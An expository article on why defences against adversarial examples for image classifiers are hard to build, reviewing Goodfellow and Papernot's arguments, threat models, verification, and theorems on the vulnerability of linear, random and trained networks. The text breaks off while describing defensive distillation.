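# Why defences against adversarial examples are hard to build

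## Adversarial examples and the two reasons given for why defences fail

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The attacker changes only the input, not the model, for example by slightly altering the pixels of a photograph or putting stickers on a stop sign. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a nearly identical image that the network misclassified. Researchers have proposed defences ever since, and other researchers have broken many of them.

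In February 2017 Ian Goodfellow, who had worked on that first paper, and Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, asked why defence is so much harder than attack. They gave two reasons, one about the mathematics of the attacker's search and the other about the very large number of inputs a model may receive.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a vector of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Most classifiers compute a probability for every label and return the label with the highest probability. The loss, L(f(x), y), measures how wrong the output is when the correct label is y. The usual loss for neural networks is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. Cross-entropy is zero when that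 probability is 1 and grows without limit as it approaches 0.

Training adjusts a model's parameters to lower the average loss over many labelled examples. This is practical because an algorithm called backpropagation efficiently computes the gradient, a vector of the rates at which the loss changes with each parameter. Backpropagation can just as efficiently compute the gradient with respect to the input, which shows how much the loss would rise if a given pixel became slightly brighter. An attacker uses this second gradient to change the pixels in ways that raise the loss, while keeping the parameters fixed.

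Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave the standard illustration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a photograph that GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, labelled "panda" with a probability of 57.7 per cent. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values and moved each value by 0.007 in the direction of its gradient's sign. A change of 0.007 corresponds to the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image. GoogLeNet labelled the result "gibbon" with a probability of 99.3 per cent, although a person sees the same panda in both pictures. The cross-entropy loss rose from about 0.55 (−ln 0.577) to at least 4.96, since "panda" could have at most the remaining 0.7 per cent of the probability.

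### What the attacker may do

An attacker with no restrictions could swap the photograph for one of a gibbon, and then "gibbon" would be the right answer. Any claim about robustness therefore needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and which changes to the input are allowed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, recommends writing the threat model as a game, with a set of moves and a cost function for each side. If the attacker moves first, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender must publish a model first, the attacker can study it and adapt the attack to it. Goodfellow regards the extreme difficulty of defending against such adaptive attacks as the main reason the problem remains unsolved.

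Most research restricts the attacker to a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of an ordinary input x. The difference d between the altered input and x is the perturbation, and the norm measures its size. The L2 norm is straight-line distance, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. An L-infinity ball therefore lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε. The panda's perturbation lies in an L-infinity ball of radius 0.007.

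The choice of norm matters because the norm ball is used to extend a known label to nearby points that nobody has checked, so the whole ball should belong to one class. Goodfellow tested this on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. A picture of a 4 with random noise of up to 0.3 on each pixel is still a 4, and its L2 distance from the clean picture is 4.8. The closest two digits of different classes, a 4 and a 9, are only 2.83 apart, so an L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 can also include digits of another class. The L-infinity norm avoids this problem here, since the noisy 4 is 0.3 from the clean picture and the nearest pair of different digits is 0.76 apart. Even so, Goodfellow calls the norm ball a toy game, useful for basic research because it is clear and hard, and warns that real attacks will not stay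 inside it. Stickers on a stop sign are an example of an attack that falls outside the ball.

With a threat model in place, the attacker's problem fits on one line. Given an input x with correct label y, find the perturbation that achieves

max L(f(x + d), y), over all allowed d.

For an L-infinity ball, a perturbation d is allowed if ‖d‖∞ ≤ ε, which means no pixel changes by more than ε. The panda attack approximately maximises the loss under this constraint by treating the loss as linear near x, with slope equal to the gradient. A linear loss increases most when every pixel changes by ε in the direction given by the sign of the gradient at that pixel.

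The defender's task follows from the attacker's. A provable defence is one with a mathematical argument that a stated set of attacks fails, including attacks that nobody has yet invented. It must show that

for all x that may occur, max L(f(x + d), y) stays low.

With cross-entropy, a loss below ln 2, about 0.69, guarantees a correct prediction, because the correct label then has more than half of the probability. The clean panda's loss is 0.55, so it meets this condition. The defender has to show that the loss stays below 0.69 for every picture in the ball around the panda, and then show the same for every other picture the classifier might be given.

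### The two reasons

In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot first argue that it is "hard to construct a theoretical model of the adversarial example crafting process". Crafting an adversarial example means solving the maximisation problem above, which is non-linear and non-convex for neural networks. In a convex problem, a point from which no small step increases the objective is the maximum, and theory can describe where it lies. The loss of a neural network, as a function of its input, can have many such points. A search that follows the gradient stops at one of them and gives no way to check whether the loss is higher elsewhere in the ball. Szegedy and colleagues had already met this difficulty when constructing attacks. Their method for finding the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label would be exact if the loss were convex,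 but for neural networks it gives only an approximation.

This ignorance harms defenders far more than attackers, because an attacker needs only one point that causes an error, while a defender needs to know that none exists. In *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs*, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot (2018) concede that the attacker's optimisation problem is in principle intractable for most interesting models, but report that gradient-based searches reliably succeed, with success rates near 100 per cent against ordinary models on typical benchmarks. They presume that this is because a point can cause an error without being the optimum.

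As worded in 2017, though, the argument overstates what a defender needs. Describing the solutions of the attacker's problem would be enough for a proof, but so would an upper bound on the loss throughout the ball, and one can sometimes prove such a bound without knowing where the loss is highest. Certified defences take this route. The argument (the "optimisation argument" from here on) is therefore a claim about missing tools, and better tools could weaken it.

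The other reason Goodfellow and Papernot give is that adversarial examples require a model to produce good outputs for every possible input, whereas models work well on only a very small part of the inputs they might encounter. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take 2^784 forms, or about 10^236, while common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10^80. Nearly all of the possible pictures look like static, and no training set provides any information about most of them.

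Machine learning researchers could tolerate this for a long time because of how they measure accuracy. They count the share of correct answers on test inputs, which are assumed to be drawn independently from the same distribution as the training data and make up a tiny part of the input space. Goodfellow points out in his lecture that an attacker violates both parts of this assumption. The attacker's inputs come from a different distribution because they are chosen to be unusual, and they are not independent because an attacker who finds one mistake can send it repeatedly. A model with 99 per cent accuracy can therefore be wrong on every input an attacker sends. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had earlier compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village because they work well on typical data but can fail on other inputs.

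Whether this coverage argument applies depends on the definition of an adversarial example. If the attacker must start from an ordinary image and stay in a small ball around it, the model only has to behave well near ordinary images, and the static does not matter. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) contains the definition that Goodfellow now prefers, under which an adversarial example is any input intentionally designed to cause a mistake and need not resemble anything. His example is a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, which a strong vision model tagged only as "material". Under that definition, the attacker can use any of the 10^236 pictures.

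OpenAI's post, published nine days after the other one, gives both reasons in almost the same words. It hardly counts as independent support, since Goodfellow and Papernot were two of its six authors. It adds that each defence its authors had tested blocked one kind of attack but left an opening for an attacker who knew about the defence. This was true of adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, and of defensive distillation, which smooths the model's outputs.

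The two arguments can be tested separately. If a formula gave the maximum exactly for some class of models, the optimisation argument would no longer apply to them. If those models were still easy to fool, missing theory could not be the only problem. The coverage argument would lose its force for a model that had to answer only on a small, well-defined set of inputs, and any remaining difficulty would have to come from finding the maximum.

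### Testing and verification

In *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (June 2017), Goodfellow and Papernot discussed what would count as evidence that a defence works. Testing means running a system under various conditions and watching for defects. Verification means giving a convincing argument that no defect will appear anywhere in a wide range of conditions, including untried ones. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs". A tester who finds n inputs that cause failure knows that at least n exist, but security requires knowing that at most n exist.

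Each perturbation that a tester tries gives one value of the loss, and the largest value found is a lower bound on the maximum loss over all allowed perturbations. Trying more perturbations can raise this bound, but it never gives an upper bound. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs for which no allowed perturbation causes an error. Because an attack can miss perturbations that cause errors, it can overestimate robust accuracy but not underestimate it.

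An early experiment by Szegedy and colleagues shows how misleading a lower bound can be. They trained a small network on handwritten digits and computed perturbations, averaging 0.058 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, that reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5 per cent of the images. Testing with random noise alone would therefore have made the network look robust. The inputs that cause errors lie in regions so small that random noise almost never reaches them, but a search that follows the gradient finds them easily.

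A weak attack misleads in the same way, and a low success rate may mean only that the researcher programmed the attack badly. Goodfellow and Papernot built CleverHans, a software library with standard versions of known attacks, to reduce this risk. Their June post overstated its value by claiming that high accuracy against a CleverHans attack "conclusively shows that the defense is strong", which contradicts their argument a few paragraphs earlier. They corrected this a year later in an article with McDaniel, where they wrote that high accuracy shows only that the defence overcomes that implementation of that attack, and that standard tests are no substitute for verification.

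Verification was at an early stage in 2017. Existing systems could prove that a network's label stays constant in some neighbourhood of one chosen input, but Goodfellow and Papernot saw two gaps in these proofs. First, nobody can list all the inputs around which the label should be constant, because nobody can imagine all future photographs. Second, the choice of neighbourhood is somewhat arbitrary. Human observers agree on the label within a small norm ball, but the true region of constant class is presumably larger, and nobody knows how to specify its shape. Both gaps belong to the coverage argument, and a perfect method for computing the maximum would not close them.

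A compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, does not have to handle every input correctly. The definition of a programming language can declare that certain programs have undefined behaviour, and anyone verifying the compiler has to consider only the rest. A standard classifier has no such exemption, because it assigns a label to every vector of the right length. When Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy ran GoogLeNet on just the perturbation from their panda example, a pattern of coloured speckle, its top label was "nematode", with a probability of 8.2 per cent.

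Goodfellow and Papernot hold that verification must begin by defining the set of legal inputs, those that the model ought to classify correctly. A language standard can define the legal inputs to a compiler, but nothing comparable exists for photographs of pandas. People train classifiers precisely because they cannot write down in code which inputs belong to which class.

### Hopeless, or like cryptography

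Goodfellow and Papernot observe in their February post that the defender seems to have the advantage in cryptography, since under reasonable assumptions, such as a correct implementation, a sender can reliably transmit a message that the attacker cannot decrypt. Machine learning has a similar defence in differential privacy, a formal guarantee that a randomised algorithm, such as a training procedure, does not expose individual users' data. The guarantee assumes nothing about what the adversary knows or can do, so it also covers future attacks. Physical conflict seems to favour the attacker, since building a nuclear bomb is much easier than building a city that can withstand one. Goodfellow and Papernot leave open which of these cases defending a classifier resembles. It may be theoretically hopeless, or an optimal strategy may exist that gives the defender the advantage.

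The analogy with cryptography is weak in one respect. A cryptographer can choose a function that makes a proof easier, and the designer of a differentially private algorithm can add noise until the guarantee holds. But the designer of a classifier has to match existing categories, such as pandas and gibbons, which were not chosen to make proofs easier.

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996, states that all supervised learning algorithms have the same average accuracy on new inputs across all possible datasets. With two labels, A and B, every labelling that makes a new input an A has a counterpart that agrees on all the training data but makes that input a B, so each algorithm is right half the time on average. This seems at first to imply that all algorithms are equally vulnerable and that no defence can be better than any other.

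The average, however, includes worlds in which labels change at random from one point to the next. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that learning is possible only if such artificial cases are excluded. Researchers who study adversarial examples exclude them by assuming that a small perturbation does not change the correct label. The average then no longer includes a world where a change of one grey level changes the correct label from panda to gibbon, so the theorem in its ordinary form does not apply. It therefore does not prove that defence is hopeless, though the assumption does not supply a defence either.

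The open question in 2017 was whether some other version of the theorem holds against adversaries. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues had begun to address it in *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016). They proved that, for a fixed data distribution and a fixed class of functions from which the learner may choose, the expected loss rises with the probability that an attacker is present. They also proved that a richer class of functions can lower the loss again. However, a richer class typically needs more training examples to avoid overfitting.

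*Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) soon followed with a stronger result, concluding that on a very broad class of data distributions any classifier with even a little accuracy is vulnerable to adversarial attack. This suggests that defence is hopeless only under the paper's assumptions about the data distribution and the threat model. The paper also raises the possibility that the usual threat models, which assume norm-bounded perturbations and unlimited queries to the model, allow the attacker too much.

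## Linear classifiers and random networks, where the attack can be analysed exactly

A linear classifier with two labels, +1 and −1, is the simplest model for which the attacker's search is completely understood in theory. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and returns the sign of the resulting score, w·x + b. If y is the correct label, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. Logistic regression, the standard way to train such a classifier, uses the loss log(1 + exp(−margin)), which rises as the margin falls. The attacker therefore maximises the loss by making the margin as small as possible.

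### The worst perturbation

Adding a perturbation d changes the margin by y(w·d), a sum with one term, y·wᵢ·dᵢ, for each pixel i. No term depends on any other pixel, so the attacker can settle each pixel separately. If no pixel may change by more than ε, the lowest value a term can take is −ε|wᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by moving the pixel by ε against the sign of y·wᵢ. The worst perturbation is therefore

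d = −ε y sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The attacker needs no search and cannot get stuck at a local maximum. The perturbation depends on the input only through its label, so one pattern works equally well on every picture of a class.

A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, about 0.031, which is eight steps on the usual 255-step scale of brightness. The L1 norm of the weights is 30.72, and the attack moves the score by 0.96. If the attacker instead changes every value by 8/255 but picks the signs at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical change in the score is 0.031 × 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The attack moves the score 55 times as far as the noise does, although a person would find the two equally faint.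 An image correctly classified with a score of 0.5 is 29 standard deviations from an error under random noise, but the attack causes an error by lowering the score to −0.46.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this damage grows with the number of input values. With n values and weights of average size s, the attack reduces the margin by εsn, while the L-infinity norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Many changes too small to notice add up to a large change in the score. The damage is proportional to n only if the weights keep their size as n increases. If training holds the L2 norm of w constant instead, the individual weights shrink and the damage grows with √n, which still makes large images easier to attack than small ones. A logistic regression model told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent, and the exact attack with ε = 0.25 raised that rate to 99 per cent.

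### A complete defence within the ball

The formula is as useful to the defender as to the attacker. Since the worst margin in the ball is the ordinary margin minus ε‖w‖₁, the defender can train directly on the worst case by minimising the average of

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))).

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this objective in 2014. (Their printed formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which gives the wrong sign when y is −1.) The objective is convex in w and b, so training can reach its global minimum. A tester can then compute robust accuracy exactly by counting the test inputs whose margin exceeds ε‖w‖₁. For each of those inputs, the comparison is a certificate, a proof that the prediction stays the same throughout the ball. With ten labels, each input needs nine such comparisons, one between the correct label and each other label, using the difference of their weight vectors in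 place of w.

If some w achieves a positive worst-case margin on the data, gradient descent on this objective converges to the direction of w that maximises that margin. Li and colleagues proved this in 2020 for step sizes that shrink exponentially with √n, which are far too small to use on images. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) strengthens their result and proves faster convergence.

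The optimisation argument fails for linear classifiers, because a full theory of crafting exists for them and a provable defence follows directly from it. Minimising the worst-case loss finds the best linear model under attack, but that model may still make many mistakes, because a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and also give different points different labels. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that when a model already underfits, meaning that it is too simple for its training data, adversarial training makes the underfitting worse. The defence also covers nothing outside the ball. The score grows without limit as an input moves along w, so the classifier is most confident about inputs that may resemble no picture, and the coverage argument still applies.

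### The linearity explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are too linear. The common guess in 2014 was that they came from the networks' extreme non-linearity, perhaps together with overfitting. Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its graph is two straight pieces. Designers like such units because they make training easy. Even with older S-shaped units, designers tune the network so that the units operate mostly in the nearly straight part of the curve.

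If a network is nearly linear around x, the exact attack on a linear model should nearly work on the network as well. The panda attack relies on this, with the gradient of the loss taking over the role of the weights:

d = ε sign(∇ₓL).

Goodfellow and colleagues call this the fast gradient sign method. It requires one gradient computation, and on logistic regression it gives exactly the worst perturbation. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, a linear classifier with ten labels misclassified 99.9 per cent of the perturbed images, and a maxout network, whose units return the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4 per cent. The maxout network assigned an average probability of 97.6 per cent to its wrong answers. With ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15 per cent.

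Training on random noise hardly helped, as one would expect from the linear example, where random changes tend to cancel out. Goodfellow and colleagues trained maxout networks on digits with random changes of up to ε in each pixel, and the networks still misclassified 86.2 or 90.4 per cent of the images altered by the fast gradient sign method, depending on the kind of noise used in training.

The success of single-step attacks is good evidence that the loss is close enough to linear for one step to cause an error. It does not explain why a function built from thousands of nonlinear pieces should be so close to linear. The first precise explanations are for networks with random weights.

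### Why one step is enough on a random network

A network's weights are usually random before training starts, and for Gaussian weights probability theory can predict the size of nearly every quantity an attacker cares about. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k) Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x), summed over j from 1 to k.

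Here k is the width, the number of hidden neurons. Each wⱼ is a vector of n independent Gaussian weights with variance 1/n, each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, and ψ is the activation function, such as ReLU. The network labels x by the sign of f(x). The input has L2 norm √n, so its coordinates have a typical size of about 1, and the size of an attack is also measured in the L2 norm.

The argument depends on three magnitudes, the first of which is the typical size of the output f(x). Each wⱼ·x is a standard Gaussian, and f(x) sums k terms with random signs and divides by √k, so by the central limit theorem its typical size is a constant independent of n and k. For ReLU it is √(1/2), about 0.71.

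The gradient of f with respect to x is a similar sum of the vectors wⱼ, which have length about 1 and point in nearly perpendicular directions. Its length is also a constant, again about 0.71 for ReLU.

The curvature measures how quickly the gradient changes as x moves. The second derivative of f along any one direction chosen in advance is about 1/n. But an attacker can look for the most curved direction, and the number of substantially different directions grows exponentially with n. A bound that covers all of them is larger by a factor of about √n, so the curvature is at most about 1/√n in every direction, up to logarithmic factors.

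Moving x by a distance r therefore changes the gradient by at most about r/√n. The gradient has constant length, so this change is negligible as long as r is much smaller than √n, the length of the input, and f behaves like a linear function. The distance at which a linear function changes sign is its value divided by the length of its gradient. Both are constants here, so the distance is about 1, or ‖x‖/√n. An image with 3,072 values has length about 55, so a perturbation about 2 per cent as long as the input is typically enough.

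Bubeck and colleagues make this rigorous by bounding the error of the linear prediction. If a gradient step should change f by η, the actual change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change of the gradient along the way. They choose η with the opposite sign to f(x) and at least ten times its magnitude, and show that the prediction is off by at most a tenth of |η|, so the sign of f must flip.

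For smooth activation functions, the proof works at any width above a constant, provided that the width grows more slowly than exponentially in n. ReLU has no second derivative at zero, where it has a corner, so the proof for ReLU bounds the change in the gradient directly by counting the neurons that switch on or off. For a perturbation of length 1 and n = 3,072, the bound on the chance that a given neuron switches is about 7 per cent. This version requires a width of at least a constant times n log²n and less than about exp(n^0.24). It does not cover widths close to n, and neither version covers widths exponential in n.

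These results are asymptotic and have unspecified constants, so the experiments in the same paper matter. Bubeck and colleagues sampled 100 random networks for each setting, with 100 inputs per network, and looked for the smallest gradient step that changed the label. The average step stayed roughly constant as the dimension and the width grew, as the theory predicts, and networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way. The label flipped for every input once n and k exceeded 50, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient. With a gradient of length 0.7, that is a perturbation of length 14, twice the length of an input with 50 values.

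For ReLU networks, a step along the fixed direction Σ aⱼwⱼ also works in place of one along the gradient at x. Because this direction doesn't depend on x, the same perturbation can work on many inputs, much as a single perturbation can for a linear classifier.

### Deeper, wider and convolutional networks

Daniely and Schacham (2020) proved the first result of this kind a year earlier, in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*. It covers ReLU networks of any fixed depth, but each layer's width must be a vanishingly small fraction of the previous layer's. The attacker follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, along a path of length about ‖x‖/√n, again up to logarithmic factors.

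Their proof relies on a property of random matrices rather than on near-linearity. A random matrix that greatly reduces the dimension can still produce outputs in every direction after losing many of its columns, and a ReLU layer in effect deletes the columns that belong to inactive neurons. The gradient's length therefore stays above a fixed value everywhere near x, so an attacker who keeps following the gradient downhill lowers the output at a steady rate until its sign changes.

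Daniely and Schacham stress that their theorem holds for any distribution of inputs. Other theorems use concentration of measure, a geometric property of high-dimensional spaces, to show that every classifier fails on certain distributions. In Daniely and Schacham's theorem, the vulnerability comes from the network, and it persists even on tasks for which a robust classifier exists. They consider these the interesting tasks, since people evidently recognise pandas without being fooled by faint noise.

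In 2021, Bartlett and colleagues extended the one-step attack to deeper ReLU networks, but their result still required the width to be less than exponential. This left open the possibility that extremely wide random networks, which behave like Gaussian processes (a standard statistical model of random functions), were more robust than narrower ones. Montanari and Wu (2022) ruled this out in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their theorem has no upper limit on the width and also applies to Gaussian processes. It holds for almost any continuous activation function whose derivative grows no faster than a polynomial.

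Montanari and Wu managed this by proving less about the function. Bubeck and colleagues had shown that f is nearly linear in every direction around x, whereas Montanari and Wu analyse f only along the line that the attacker follows. This is difficult because the line depends on the same random weights as f. But the layer's response to x depends only on the component of each weight vector along x. They hold this component fixed and treat the rest as fresh, independent randomness, which lets them calculate how f(x) and the output at the perturbed point vary together. For general activation functions, they prove only that the attack's success probability tends to one, without saying how fast. A second theorem gives explicit probabilities for activation functions with bounded slope.

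All of these networks are fully connected, meaning that each neuron receives every output of the previous layer. Image classifiers more often use convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in the picture, so a random convolutional layer has far fewer independent random numbers for its size. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proved that random convolutional ReLU networks of fixed depth have nearby adversarial examples whatever their width. If the activation functions are odd, meaning that ψ(−t) = −ψ(t), only the first layer has to be random, and the later layers can be anything independent of it. The proof doesn't give a method for finding the adversarial examples.

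In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel supplied a method in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. It is again a single gradient step. For an input with values between −1 and 1, a step of constant length changes the label with probability at least 0.95. If most of the values are not close to zero, this length is again about ‖x‖/√n. In general the distance can't be much smaller, because even a random linear classifier requires a perturbation of that order.

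Daniely and Mehalel show that, with high probability, the output at x is at most some constant a, the gradient at x has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance 2a/C of x. The gradient therefore has length at least 2C/3 throughout that ball. An attacker who follows the gradient downhill for a distance 2a/C lowers the output by at least 4a/3, which is more than a, so the sign flips. Most of the paper is devoted to bounding the change in the gradient. This bound requires that no convolutional layer stretches a vector by more than a constant factor, which they prove by splitting the layer into frequencies, on which it acts separately.

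The theorem assumes that the depth is fixed, that the number of channels does not increase too much from layer to layer, and that the activation function has a continuous second derivative. The last condition excludes ReLU but allows its smooth variants. The authors conjecture that ReLU networks behave the same way.

### Networks after training

Networks used in practice have trained weights, and training could in principle remove the weakness found in random networks. A small experiment by Daniely and Schacham suggests that ordinary training does not. They trained ReLU networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, with each picture scaled to a length of 28, and then used gradient descent to search for adversarial examples starting from 1,000 pictures. For most of these pictures, the search found an adversarial example at a distance of a few units, compared with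 the distance of about 1 that the theory predicts for random weights.

Proving theorems about trained networks requires knowing something about the weights that training produces. The theory of lazy training provides this knowledge for networks so wide that each neuron's weights barely move from their initial values while the network as a whole still learns. Theorists have studied this case closely because they can prove that such networks fit their training data and perform well on new data. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) showed that these networks are still vulnerable to a one-step attack.

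The analysis covers two-layer ReLU networks with k neurons, in which no neuron's weight vector has moved by more than a constant divided by √k. Each neuron's contribution to the output is also scaled by 1/√k, so together these movements can change the output by a constant, which is enough to learn the labels. They can also change the gradient by at most a constant, but in the paper's scaling, with inputs of length 1, the gradient starts with a length of about √n. Training can therefore correct the network's answers while leaving the gradient large. A gradient step of length about 1/√n still flips the label, and the robust error is at least 90 per cent for any distribution of inputs on the unit sphere.

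This holds for all networks in the lazy region at once, whichever algorithm selected the weights. That includes adversarial training, if it keeps the weights that close to their starting point. A defence that works on these networks has to move the weights further from that point.

The theorem may not apply to networks of ordinary size, because it requires a width of at least n^2.4 and at most a constant times exp(n^0.24). For n = 3,072, the lower limit is about 230 million neurons, while exp(n^0.24) is only about 960. No width satisfies both conditions unless the unspecified constant is enormous. If the constant is 1, the network needs around three million input values before any width does. Experiments by Wang and colleagues still support the prediction at ordinary sizes, with robust accuracy dropping sharply at perturbations of about 1/√n. But robust accuracy rose when they let the weights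 move further from initialisation, so the result may have little bearing on networks that train outside the lazy region.

The analysis in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) does not require the weights to stay near their initial values. Earlier work had shown that once gradient flow on the logistic loss classifies all the training data correctly, the direction of the weights converges to that of a stationary point of the problem of making the weights as small as possible while keeping every training margin at 1 or more. In a linear classifier, small weights with a fixed margin mean a large distance between the data and the boundary, so this tendency favours robustness. Vardi and colleagues prove that in two-layer ReLU networks it can favour non-robust solutions instead.

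Their simplest example has n training points, each with the value √n in one coordinate and zero elsewhere. Half of the points have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks, each with one neuron per training point, classify all of them with a margin of exactly 1:

- In the robust network, neuron j has the weights 2xⱼ/n and a bias of −1. The bias keeps it silent unless the input is close to xⱼ, and a perturbation shorter than √n/2 cannot wake any of the other neurons.
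- In the fragile network, neuron j has the weights xⱼ/n and no bias. At each training point all the other neurons sit exactly at the threshold, where the slightest push activates them.

The second network has smaller weights, so training tends to favour it. To make it misclassify a point labelled +1, the attacker adds 4/n times the sum of all the points labelled −1. Each of the n/2 negative neurons then contributes −4/n. Together they contribute −2, which lowers the output from 1 to −1. The perturbation has length 2√2, about 2.8, however large n is. With 3,072 coordinates, the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7.

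The general theorem covers m training points of length √n that are nearly perpendicular to one another, with a fixed share of each label. There is a network that resists perturbations proportional to √n, but every network to which gradient flow can converge changes its labels under a perturbation of order √(n/m). This perturbation is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ and works on every training point, up to sign. It depends only on the data, so it also fools every other two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow might produce from them. This matches earlier experimental findings that a single perturbation can fool a network on many inputs and that perturbations made for one network often fool another.

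The theorem covers at most about n training points when they are exactly perpendicular, and about √n when they are random. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues found the same weakness with as many as n^1.5 points. One short perturbation flipped the classification of all the points at or near the minimum margin, which made up at least 92 per cent of the data, and changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, a network trained on random labels can only memorise the examples, and real images come in clusters, which the basic theorem excludes.

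Whether the data are clustered may matter a good deal. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a proof by Min and Vidal that gradient flow does find robust networks on clustered data with a modified ReLU. The paper's own result concerns a case where training approaches the most robust boundary, but too slowly. The network has two ReLU neurons and the data consist of two points, −1 and +1, so the most robust boundary is at 0. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards 0, but its distance from 0 after t steps is proportional to 1/ln t. Halving the remaining distance therefore means squaring the number of steps, say from a million to a trillion. How much this slowness reduces robustness depends on the initial weights, since nearly balanced weights put the boundary close to 0 from the start.

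The failure that Vardi and colleagues describe fits neither of Goodfellow and Papernot's reasons why defences are hard to build, because the attack has an explicit formula and the errors lie close to the training points. A robust network exists, but training with the standard objective leads away from it. This suggests changing the objective, as in the linear case, where adding ε‖w‖₁ was enough.

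### Proving an attack and proving a defence

For a network there is no such formula to add. The theorems above show that one particular perturbation succeeds on an undefended network, but a defence needs a bound over the whole ball. Montanari and Wu analyse the function along only one line, so their result doesn't cover the rest of the ball. Bubeck and colleagues show that the function is nearly linear in every direction, which also implies that no perturbation much shorter than |f(x)| divided by the length of the gradient can change the label. Theory therefore describes the attacker's problem for a random network of this kind almost as fully as for a linear classifier, but the guaranteed distance is too short to be a useful defence.

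This analysis depends on the Gaussian weights, and a successful defence would have to destroy the properties it relies on. Adversarial training already does this in part. It produces networks that partly resist the fast gradient sign method, but Madry and colleagues showed in 2018 that attacks with several gradient steps still fool them. Near an input, the loss of such a network is no longer close enough to linear for one step to find the worst point, and Bubeck and colleagues consider explaining this theoretically an open challenge. Computing the exact worst case instead is hard, because exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

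## Defensive distillation and other defences that hide the gradient

A defender who cannot bound the loss over the whole ball can still try to make the attacker's search fail. Most searches follow the gradient, so a network whose gradient is zero near ordinary images gives them no direction to move in. Many defences worked this way, often without their designers intending it. The best known is defensive distillation. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) proposed it fifteen months before Papernot and Goodfellow wrote down their two reasons.

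### Training at a high temperature

The last layer of most classifiers is the softmax, which turns a list of scores, one for each label, into probabilities. The scores are called logits. With logits z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of label i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T), summed over all labels j.

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. A higher temperature evens out the probabilities. If two labels have logits 10 apart, the odds between them are about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1, but only 1.1 to 1 at temperature 100. Changing the temperature doesn't change the order of the labels, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

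Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had developed distillation to make a small network imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size and used the method for robustness. It has four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with the softmax at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on every training image at the same temperature and record its probabilities. A badly written 7, for example, might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
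3. Train another network of the same shape, the distilled network, on these probabilities instead of the ordinary labels, again at the high temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the distilled network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues reasoned that ordinary labels push a network to be certain about every image, while the teacher's probabilities also show which classes resemble each other. Training on these probabilities should keep the network from fitting its training data too tightly and make it smoother around each image. They also calculated that every derivative of the softmax output with respect to a pixel contains a factor 1/T, so for fixed logits a high temperature makes the output less sensitive. They expected the weights to preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but presented this as an intuition that needed more formal analysis.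 They also noted that perfect training would make the distilled network identical to its teacher, so any benefit of the soft labels had to come from imperfect training.

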